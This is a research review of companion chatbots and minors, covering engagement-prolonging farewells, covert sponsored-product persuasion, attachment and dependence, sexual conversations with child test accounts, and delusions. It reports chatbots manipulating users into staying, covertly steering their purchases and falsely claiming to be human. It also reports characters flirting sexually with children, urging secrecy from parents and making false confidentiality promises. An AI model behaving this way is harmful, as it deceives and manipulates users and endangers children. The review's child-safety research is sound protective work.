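De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied neutrally, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the other manipulative replies, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

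Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led some people to write back after other replies. Enjoyment was not what kept people talking. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75% of users repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. The extra time was short, but a teenager trying to go to bed could face the same tactic every night.

Another 1,137 adults read these replies as if they came from a fictional company's app. Their intention to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a reply pleading that the chatbot needed the user, and 74 after one in which it grabbed the user's arm. It averaged 43 after the hint, which was not significantly different from neutral. The hint had kept people longest but did not measurably increase the intention to stop using the app, so companies may have little commercial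 reason to drop it.

### Advertising and product recommendations

A chatbot can promote a product while answering a question, whereas advertisements beside search results are separate from the results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or one of five leading models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

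| How the service promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without users noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

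The accuracy column shows the share of books each participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants, with those who noticed no promotion counted as zero. Random choice would have led about 20% of people to a sponsored book, so placement alone made little difference, while active persuasion roughly tripled the rate. Labels and a warning did not reduce it significantly. The covert version, the clearest case of hidden influence in these experiments, was less effective but still doubled the rate expected from random choice.

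The participants were not obviously worse off. They were about as likely as people who had used the search engine to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and most who kept it still chose to after Salvi and colleagues told them about the sponsorship. But because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were on average no worse than the others. A real advertiser might pay to promote something overpriced or unsuitable, such as a diet product for a 14-year-old.

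Some advertising rules already protect minors. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. This should cover a chatbot's sales pitch, but a friendly recommendation that never tells the child to buy is harder to classify. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but it defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which does not obviously describe a private chat. Rules that rely on labels may also have little effect, since labels barely changed what adults chose.

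### How much of this applies to minors

The experiments on politics, conspiracy theories, farewells and shopping all recruited adults. The closest evidence about adolescents comes from research on simpler software. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) studied 113 teenagers, mostly about 17, playing a computer game in which each pump of a virtual balloon could earn more points or burst it. They played alone and with an on-screen avatar that either urged them on or told them to be careful.

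Teenagers pumped about 10% less with the cautious avatar than alone. With the avatar that urged them on, they pumped almost exactly as much as they did alone. The increase in risk-taking that Nagata and colleagues describe therefore appears only in comparison with the cautious avatar. The experiment shows that a virtual character can restrain older teenagers in a game, but gives no good evidence that it can make them take more risks. It made no difference whether the avatar looked like a robot or a person. The avatars used simple phrases of encouragement or caution, whereas a chatbot can answer a teenager's objections.

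Other experiments have had mixed results on whether younger people are easier to influence. *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making* describes a study of 157 people aged 10 to 26, who took more risks after seeing the choices of a risk-prone virtual agent. The increase was largest in the youngest. But in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014) gave people advice from fictitious peers and found that adults followed risky advice on high-risk gambles more than adolescents did. Adolescents tended to resist safe advice on those gambles. The study included only 40 adolescents and 28 adults.

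Some findings from adults probably apply to children too. A chatbot can produce claims faster than people of any age can check them. In the comparison with debaters, AI had a somewhat larger advantage over human persuaders among participants who knew less about the issue, and children usually know less. In the conspiracy experiments, Americans who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade, and some children trust it too much.

 

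Other findings may not apply to teenagers, who might skip a 294-word message that a paid adult would read, or resist it because they resent being told what to think. The adult results also cannot show how large the effects would be at age 13 or how long they would last. Researchers could study some of this safely by testing messages meant to help, such as different wordings of a reminder to stop chatting and go to sleep.

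## Attachment and emotional dependence

A teenager is attached to a chatbot character only if they feel a bond with it and would miss it. Heavy use alone does not show attachment, because a teenager may ignore a reminder to stop chatting either because the character feels like a friend or because an essay is due in the morning.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce and that interferes with the rest of their life. A 15-year-old who looks forward to an evening chat with a favourite character is attached. If she has tried to cut down and failed, and now skips football practice to keep talking, she is probably dependent. Reliance on AI for thinking or schoolwork is a separate issue. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante et al., 2026) cites research in which students who used AI got more problems right but understood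 the concepts less well.

### What makes a chatbot feel like company

People readily anthropomorphise a machine that talks, attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to it. Developers can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how much difference that makes. They found a set of numbers that, when added to a model's internal calculations, made its replies more personal, with more jokes, claims of feelings and experiences, and interest in the user. Subtracting the numbers made the replies cold and formal. The researchers created five versions by varying the amount, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

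People who talked to the warmer versions scored 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to the colder ones. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 14 points higher on seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. After the four weeks, they scored 5 points higher on belief that AI is conscious. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, perhaps because the warmest version seemed false. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already on the warm side, though less so than the version that produced the most attachment.

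Some companion chatbots claim to be human or to have feelings. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several about this in November 2026. One character on Character.AI replied that she was human, and an Oscar Wilde character claimed to feel pain and joy. A chatbot on Nastia, another companion service, replied that it was not quite human but felt "very much alive".

Chatbots give such answers partly because they are playing a persona, and an honest answer would break character. An adult may enjoy the Wilde reply as fiction, but a child may believe it.

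Kirk and colleagues also tested whether memory of earlier chats strengthens attachment by giving only some participants a chatbot with memory. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on how attached they became. Even without memory, the warmer versions seemed more personalised than the colder ones. Memory might have a greater effect after a year of shared history than after a month.

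Unlike a friend, a chatbot is also available at any hour, and the user doesn't have to listen to its problems in return. In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, people who saw AI as warm, reliable and available tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. This evidence is only correlational, and being dependent on a chatbot might well lead people to describe it more favourably.

The main experiment on whether a human voice increases attachment to a chatbot had a more complicated result than might be expected. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also assigned each person to discuss personal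 topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

People spent longer with the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day) and the neutral voice (5.6) than with text (4.4). Among people who used ChatGPT for similar amounts of time, those with a voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text, although this advantage shrank with longer use. This second comparison isn't fully randomised, because the voice affected how long people talked. Text users also revealed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking aloud.

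Neither experiment included minors. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a study in which teenagers tended to prefer a more relational style of AI. The preference seemed stronger among those with more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and peers, so this style may appeal most to teenagers with the least support elsewhere.

### Measuring dependence without calling everything addiction

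There is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction, so researchers measure dependence with questionnaires. Many of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed used questions written for other habits, including social media, smartphones and, in one case, fast food. Researchers who use these questions assume that chatbot use can become the same kind of addiction.

Some questionnaires also mix signs of a problem with signs of ordinary use. One includes the statement "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", which suggests a loss of control. It also includes a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which a pupil could agree with just because ChatGPT is convenient. If researchers combine the answers into one score, they can mistake enthusiasm for addiction.

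The word "dependence" has several meanings. In *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress*, it means relying on AI for academic work. The scale in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* includes worries about competition and about being replaced by AI. Students who scored higher on that scale were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which would be odd if the scale measured addiction. One possible explanation given in the study is that these students were more engaged with their work.

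Researchers could measure dependence better by asking whether users have tried and failed to cut down, and whether chatbot use has interfered with their sleep, schoolwork or friendships. Time spent is a poor measure on its own. A teenager who spends two hours writing a fantasy story with a chatbot may be less dependent than one who spends 20 minutes a day but panics when the app is down.

Kirk and colleagues looked for an early sign of dependence, in which people become sadder about conversations ending while they enjoy the chatbot less. 23% of participants showed this pattern. That is fewer than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that 68% became sadder about endings and 41% enjoyed the chatbot less. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.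 For people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was about one more in every 11.

### Do minors form bonds with chatbots?

The argument that attachment to chatbots harms minors rests on four claims, each of which can be true without the next: some minors form bonds with chatbots, these bonds displace human contact, losing this contact worsens their wellbeing, and chatbots cause all this, rather than lonely young people simply seeking them out.

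There is good evidence that some children become attached to chatbots. According to Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), 16% of vulnerable British children who used chatbots did so because they wanted a friend. The survey counted children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. Half of the vulnerable users said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 35% of all child users. Among all child users, 15% said they would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person. This preference suggests a bond more strongly than the comparison to a friend, which could mainly describe the style of the conversation.

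*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,489 posts about AI companionship from two Reddit forums for teenagers and 139 from six forums for parents. A language model sorted the posts by theme, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the teenagers' posts, 31% described using AI for emotional support or personal advice. Attachment and dependence was the risk teenagers raised most often, in 19% of their posts, compared with 16% of the parents' posts.

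This support appeared as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts but only 5% of the parents'. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents mention it less because they may notice a child chatting for hours every night but can't tell when the conversation is about a fight with a friend. Only 3% of the parents' posts described using a chatbot with the child, while 39% described restricting its use.

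These percentages show what people discuss on Reddit, not how common the experiences are. Posters are anonymous, so some may not be teenagers, and people with uneventful experiences have little reason to post. Still, Nagata and colleagues cite interviews and other qualitative studies in which adolescents and young adults reported similar problems, including distress without the chatbot, lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and relapses. Some young people evidently become dependent, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

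### Do chatbots displace other people?

Time spent with a chatbot may replace time with friends, or it may replace television or scrolling. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of this question, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for company or told them more about themselves spent less time with other people in person. Those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing.

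The links were weak. Use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people, and one standard deviation less time with people was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between intensity of use and wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person.

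The order of events is also uncertain. Although the study lasted a year, the measures of chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in this calculation all came from the second survey. Some participants might have turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

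Experiments offer less support for displacement. In the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots, users of the flattering version spent no less time with other people than users of the neutral one. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection over four weeks. But both experiments involved short conversations, which take less time from other activities than chatting for three hours every night, and an adult with a job and a partner already has company for much of the day.

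Research has firmly linked good relationships to better health and wellbeing, but the effect of losing an hour of contact depends on who it was with. A pupil who avoids bullies by staying home with a chatbot may feel better for it, at least for a while. Neugnot-Cerioli argues more broadly for protecting time with peers, because adolescents learn from arguments, embarrassment and rejection. These experiences show them that they have misjudged someone and give them practice at making up. A chatbot that is always patient and agreeable gives them little of that practice. The argument draws on developmental research and consultations with experts, but researchers have not yet shown that chatbot users become worse at friendship.

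### Does the chatbot cause loneliness, or loneliness the chatbot use?

Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the four-week study. These links held after the researchers accounted for earlier scores. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a voice or text version and a type of topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum.

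If a participant's relationship ends in the second week, she might become lonelier, see less of the friends she shared with her partner and talk to ChatGPT more. The data would then link heavy use to loneliness even if the chatbot had done her no harm. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not solve this problem, because the break-up came later. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people to use the chatbot for an hour a day and others for five minutes.

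On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes could have come from something else, such as the holidays. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing whether a design that encourages attachment is harmful. They assigned the chatbot's warmth at random, so they could show that it caused the difference in attachment. Warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. At first, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session they were only 4 points more so. By then, people had grown more attached to the warmer versions but enjoyed them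 less than at first.

In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed their feelings with a chatbot had slightly worse emotional health after four weeks than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied on the chatbot more, whereas Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence among people assigned to personal topics. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance. In both studies, talking about personal matters helped people's mood or loneliness less than one might have hoped.

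*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai et al., 2024), the longitudinal study mentioned earlier, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Distressed adolescents seemed to turn to AI to escape their problems and find social contact.

Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence was unnecessary. That was reasonable for the technology they studied, but both surveys largely predate ChatGPT, and many of the participants would have been thinking of voice assistants. Their dependence scale, adapted from one for smartphones, classed 17% of the adolescents as dependent in spring and 24% in autumn, so it may have counted a good deal of ordinary use as dependence. The study is better evidence of why unhappy teenagers turn to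 technology than of how a fluent companion chatbot affects them.

Mental health also varies with what people use chatbots for. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of young adults in which those who used generative AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less of both and were less lonely. In another study, depression among Chinese college students was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. People look for support when they feel bad, so this pattern would appear even if the chatbots helped them.

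Some causes of emotional dependence on AI lie outside the chatbot. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse were also more dependent on AI. The study measured everything at once, but chatbots are unlikely to have caused the abuse. Taking away such a child's phone would not stop it. Nagata and colleagues think distress may lead to dependence, which may then make the distress worse. That is plausible, but so far there is better evidence that distress leads to dependence than that dependence worsens distress.

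### The case for benefit

Some of the children surveyed by Internet Matters used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to. A chatbot could help these children even if it is a poor substitute for a friend.

Experiments show that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments lasting up to a week, in which talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. In a six-week study of college students, those who received a companion app designed for wellbeing improved more than those who did not.

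In another experiment, participants texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen person, and those who texted a person became less lonely. The human partners had an advantage because they had briefly met the participants face to face, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Even so, the result suggests that introducing two lonely students to each other could do more good than giving each of them a chatbot.

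Lonely people may benefit most from AI companions but also be at the greatest risk of harm. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users tended to report better wellbeing, especially if they were very lonely. It also cites research linking intensive companion use to lower wellbeing among people with little human support.

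Long-term users sometimes also report less loneliness and better wellbeing. But as *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out, a one-time survey of people who have used a product for years is not a longitudinal study. People who found their companion useless or upsetting may have stopped using it before the survey.

Young people value some things that human friends find hard to offer. Berkane and colleagues found posts about practising social skills and talking without fear of judgement. They also cite a study in which people aged 16 to 21 liked a mental health chatbot because it was anonymous and always available. In earlier research, teenagers expected a conversational machine to be a good listener because it had no emotions, and to keep secrets because it stood outside their social world. If so, a chatbot does not need to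 claim feelings in order to comfort a teenager. (Whether it really keeps secrets depends on the company's privacy policy.)

A teenager who feels less lonely after talking to a companion might find it easier to approach classmates, or might feel less need to see them. A week-long study cannot show which is more common. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. For minors, evidence of benefit comes mainly from their own accounts. These deserve weight, but they cannot show how the minors would have felt without the chatbot.

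### When a companion changes or disappears

The company that runs a companion chatbot can alter or withdraw it at any time. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and many adult users felt that their companion had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt this way were more likely to mourn the loss and to value the new version less than the old one. In further experiments, users of AI companions expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing various other products.

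Such a change may not affect everyone equally. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the consequences probably depend on the type of disruption and the design of the service. A one-evening outage differs from a permanent closure, and an update that changes a character's personality may be confusing because the name and face stay the same.

Kirk and colleagues saw a mild form of this distress even after brief daily conversations. Sadness about conversations ending rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. At the end of the study, 44% chose to say goodbye to it, although this took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high for daily users as for people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Some were probably just being polite, but those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness than those who did not.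 Most did not feel worse afterwards, though 16% of those who parted from the coldest version did.

Safety measures can cause minors to lose a companion. When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, teenagers lost characters they had talked to for months and grown attached to. A company could soften such a change by announcing it early, letting users keep their stories, pointing them to people who can help, and avoiding the guilt-inducing farewells that some companion apps use. Parents could help too, but most parents of companion users in the Australian survey did not know that their child used a companion.

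## Romantic and sexual conversations with minors

Some of the characters teenagers grow attached to play boyfriends or girlfriends, and conversations with them can become sexual. Chatbots also bring up sex when the user is talking about something else. But some conversations about sex and romance are harmless or useful, so a safeguard has to distinguish these from harmful ones.

### Four kinds of conversation

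Factual sex education means answering a minor's questions, such as how contraception works. A minor may also ask for romantic fiction, such as a story in which two 15-year-olds fall in love, which is the plot of many novels in school libraries. Escalation occurs when the chatbot starts sexual roleplay or takes a romantic scene further than the user wanted. Grooming occurs when a persona behaves like an adult preparing a child for sexual abuse, by winning the child's trust, asking for secrecy and distancing the child from parents and friends.

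A keyword filter blocks messages that contain listed words, so it can't tell these four apart. It can block an answer about contraception because of its sexual vocabulary and miss a request to keep a friendship secret, which contains none. A request for secrecy can also be innocent, for example if it's about a birthday party. The difference depends on who is speaking, how old the user is and what was said before.

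*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a test of Character.AI by the American parents' group ParentsTogether Action, describes a researcher who posed as a 13-year-old girl and told a therapist character that a 19-year-old man had asked her out. The character asked how old she was, but the app blocked her from typing her age. The character then praised her plan to lie to her parents and visit an adult man's apartment.

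### Grooming without a human abuser

A human groomer has a purpose, such as obtaining sexual images or meeting the child. A chatbot cannot meet anyone, and there is no good reason to think it has any such desire. When its replies are called grooming, the word describes a pattern in the text. The comparison is useful because a child who receives flattery and demands for secrecy may come to see them as normal, even when they come from a chatbot. But it can lead people to assume wrongly that the chatbot intended harm, or that the child faces the same danger of blackmail or physical abuse.

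In one of ParentsTogether Action's conversations, a filter blocked a message from a 21-year-old character to a 12-year-old girl. The character then pressed her to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. Abusers often persuade children to leave a moderated service this way, and the group asked whether the model had learned the tactic from predatory conversations. It might also have learned it from fiction or ordinary flirting, since adults who meet online often suggest talking elsewhere.

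### How chatbots come to write such replies

On Character.AI, users write the characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random, collected between April and August 2025, when the app still allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to chat freely.

| What the description included | Popular characters | Random sample |
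|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or a hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance, such as boss and assistant | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

A secret crush counted as intimate, so many of these characters may not have been sexual. But some descriptions paired a minor with an adult, such as a pupil with a teacher. The company screened new characters with a basic keyword filter, which worked inconsistently. The researchers reported a character described as a paedophile, and it was still online several months later.

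The descriptions show what their creators wanted, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training text. In romantic fiction, a compliment or a moment alone often leads to a kiss, so a model continuing such a scene is likely to write one too. One user complained that a character had proposed marriage after a single compliment. After unwelcome flirting, including in family roleplay, one user speculated that the model had learned from fan fiction in which consent is doubtful.

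A user's age is just another detail in the conversation, and the model can use it incorrectly. When a 14-year-old persona told an 18-year-old boyfriend character their age, the character replied as if the two were only a year apart.

Commercial incentives may contribute. If a company trains a model to keep people chatting, and flirting does that, the model will learn to flirt. Outside tests cannot show whether any company did this, but when the child accounts in ParentsTogether Action's test left romantic conversations, Character.AI sent notifications and emails urging them to return.

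Filters that judge one message at a time are another weakness. In several conversations, the filter blocked a sexual message but the scene carried on, because the model was still continuing from text that included the romantic build-up. If a filter misses one in three sexual messages and the model produces five, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the misses are independent. A filter that assessed the whole conversation could also use the user's age and any earlier requests for secrecy.

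### Tests with child accounts

ParentsTogether Action ran its test with Heat Initiative, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. Adult researchers created five accounts for fictional children aged 12 to 15. (The 12-year-old's account listed her age as 13, the minimum, but the characters were each told she was 12.) For each child, the researchers chose ten characters that might appeal to that child and already had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, stating the child's age in the first five minutes, and then had longer conversations with the 26 that introduced more ideas unprompted.

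In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies. They classified 296 of these, or about six an hour, as grooming or sexual exploitation. Adult characters flirted with the children, simulated sexual acts with them and told them to hide the relationship from their parents.

The researchers counted every harmful reply, so one long scene could add many replies to the total. They also dropped the less inventive characters, and sometimes raised sensitive topics or declared their love first. A real child might do the same, but the rate of six an hour is not an estimate of what a typical child encountered. The test does show that the app's protections failed repeatedly, even though both the account and the conversation identified the user as a minor. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* reports that Character.AI cited its rules against sexual content and grooming,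 and argued that the test accounts should have triggered its extra protections for minors.

Character.AI has since stopped minors from having open-ended chats, but state attorneys general remain concerned, and 40 of them filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case in October 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the notice quotes a test by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. In a non-sexual exchange, a character posing as a therapist promised to keep whatever the user shared between the two of them. Real therapists also promise confidentiality, but this promise was false because the company kept the conversations, and a child who believed it might reveal far more.

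The states' investigation, which followed a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them.

Other products have similar problems. Common Sense Media tested xAI's chatbot, Grok, with accounts representing teenagers. Grok's companion characters engaged in explicit erotic roleplay with game-like features. In 2026 Australia's regulator, eSafety, examined Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI and found that none had meaningful age checks. The services relied mainly on the age users gave when signing up.

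### Meta's internal guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot replies were acceptable, for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*). The document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

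Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which banned sexualising children and sexual roleplay between adults and minors. He admitted that the company had enforced the policy inconsistently. Meta declined to provide the revised document.

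If contractors followed these rules when rating replies, they could have trained the model to flirt with children. A better filter might not correct this, because engineers might build it to the same rules. The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with minors, and it stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal. However, Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* describes an earlier Wall Street Journal investigation in which Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with accounts labelled as underage.

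### How many minors have these conversations

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had one themselves could be far smaller, because many students may know the same person. For example, if 1% of students had had such a relationship, and each student had 20 friends who would tell them about one, about 19% would answer yes.

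The share of teenagers who use chatbots romantically themselves is a better guide. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarises Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, in which 8% of teenagers reported using AI companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions. This figure includes mild flirting and does not show whether the chatbot or the teenager started the interaction.

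Berkane and colleagues found that parents' Reddit posts mentioned romantic or sexual use more often than teenagers' posts did (36% against 25%). Parents raised sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of their posts, while teenagers did so in only 6%. Sexual messages stand out when a parent reads a chat log, which would explain part of the difference. Teenagers may also see less harm in conversations they chose to have, or be too embarrassed to describe the ones they didn't choose.

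Some minors clearly did not want romantic or sexual conversations with chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. One user said a chatbot continued a sexual roleplay after learning that the user was underage. Another had created a chatbot as a parent figure, but it kept making the relationship sexual. Some users edited the chatbot's messages to stop unwanted advances.

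Adults report similar experiences. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined about 800 reviews by Replika users who described sexual harassment by the chatbot, and 22% of them complained that it persisted despite their discomfort. In Character.AI forums, however, Kieserman and colleagues found far more posts complaining about too little sexual content than about too much. They did not know the posters' ages, and adults annoyed by a filter may be especially likely to post about it.

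### What the effects might be

There is little direct evidence of how these conversations affect minors. Radesky and colleagues cite research linking online grooming by people to shame, depression, anxiety and suicidality in young victims. They argue that grooming by a chatbot can have similar effects, particularly because it can be personalised, and that it can also distort a teenager's idea of healthy sexual behaviour.

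It is reasonable to worry that these conversations could harm children as grooming by a person does, but the inference is uncertain. Some of the harm from human groomers comes from threats, shared images or physical abuse, which a chatbot character cannot carry out. Children whom groomers target may also have been unhappy already. But users can have real feelings about a character they know is artificial. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

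Research on pornography is also an imperfect guide to the effects of these conversations, because much of it is correlational and a film doesn't respond to the viewer. A chatbot can ignore a user's refusal, and Namvarpour and colleagues worry that this teaches teenagers to treat consent as negotiable. This is plausible, but testing it would require following teenagers over time.

Some romantic conversations may help. One user said that practising with a chatbot gave them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another worked out what they did and did not want from a relationship. These accounts, like the accounts of harm in the same study, are anonymous and come from people who chose to post.

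### The objection to blanket blocking

Radesky and colleagues want products used by minors to contain no sexual or sensual content. The easiest way to do this is to block the whole subject, but that would also block sexual health information. In a survey of American 9- to 17-year-olds by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, 29% said they had turned to a chatbot about sensitive or personal topics, including romantic feelings (21%) and sexual health (18%). When something confusing or scary had happened to them or someone else, 30% discussed it with a chatbot. A child who describes sexual abuse has to use sexual words, so a crude filter could cut off a request for help.

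LGBT teenagers may lose the most from a broad block on sexual topics. Some cannot ask their parents about sex without revealing their sexuality, and their school may not cover the subject. A filter that treats words such as "lesbian" as sexual would even stop a question about how to come out to a friend. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues found it less awkward to try out pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit. A broad block might prevent such conversations, but one user's account does not show how many teenagers would be affected.

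However, access does not guarantee good information. In ParentsTogether Action's test, a character called Lesbian Hotline told a 13-year-old persona that she could change her sexual orientation and that there was nothing wrong with gay conversion camps. A filter for sexual content would probably not have blocked those claims.

Even a fairly accurate filter could block many legitimate questions. Suppose minors have 1,000 conversations that mention sex, of which 900 are factual and 100 are sexual roleplay. A filter that catches 90% of the roleplay and wrongly blocks 10% of the factual conversations would block 90 of each, so half of the blocked conversations would be factual. Stricter settings would catch more roleplay but also block more factual questions, and Kieserman and colleagues warn that heavy restrictions may drive users to less regulated services.

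Some of the Reddit users who were probably teenagers wanted companies to prevent sexual material without taking away the comfort and creative writing they valued. A company could do much of this by restricting the roles the chatbot plays rather than the subjects it discusses. The chatbot would answer a 14-year-old's question about contraception but refuse to play a romantic partner. Fiction is harder, because a story about two pupils' first kiss can become roleplay within a few messages if the user takes one of the parts. The company would need to keep checking who the characters are as the story develops.

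## Reinforcement of delusional beliefs

Some users stop treating a story as fiction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a conscious version of a fictional character.

### Delusions and "AI psychosis"

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought and speech.

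"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a medical diagnosis. In Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous complains that any case involving AI now gets the label, which obscures the few in which a chatbot may have caused the illness. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

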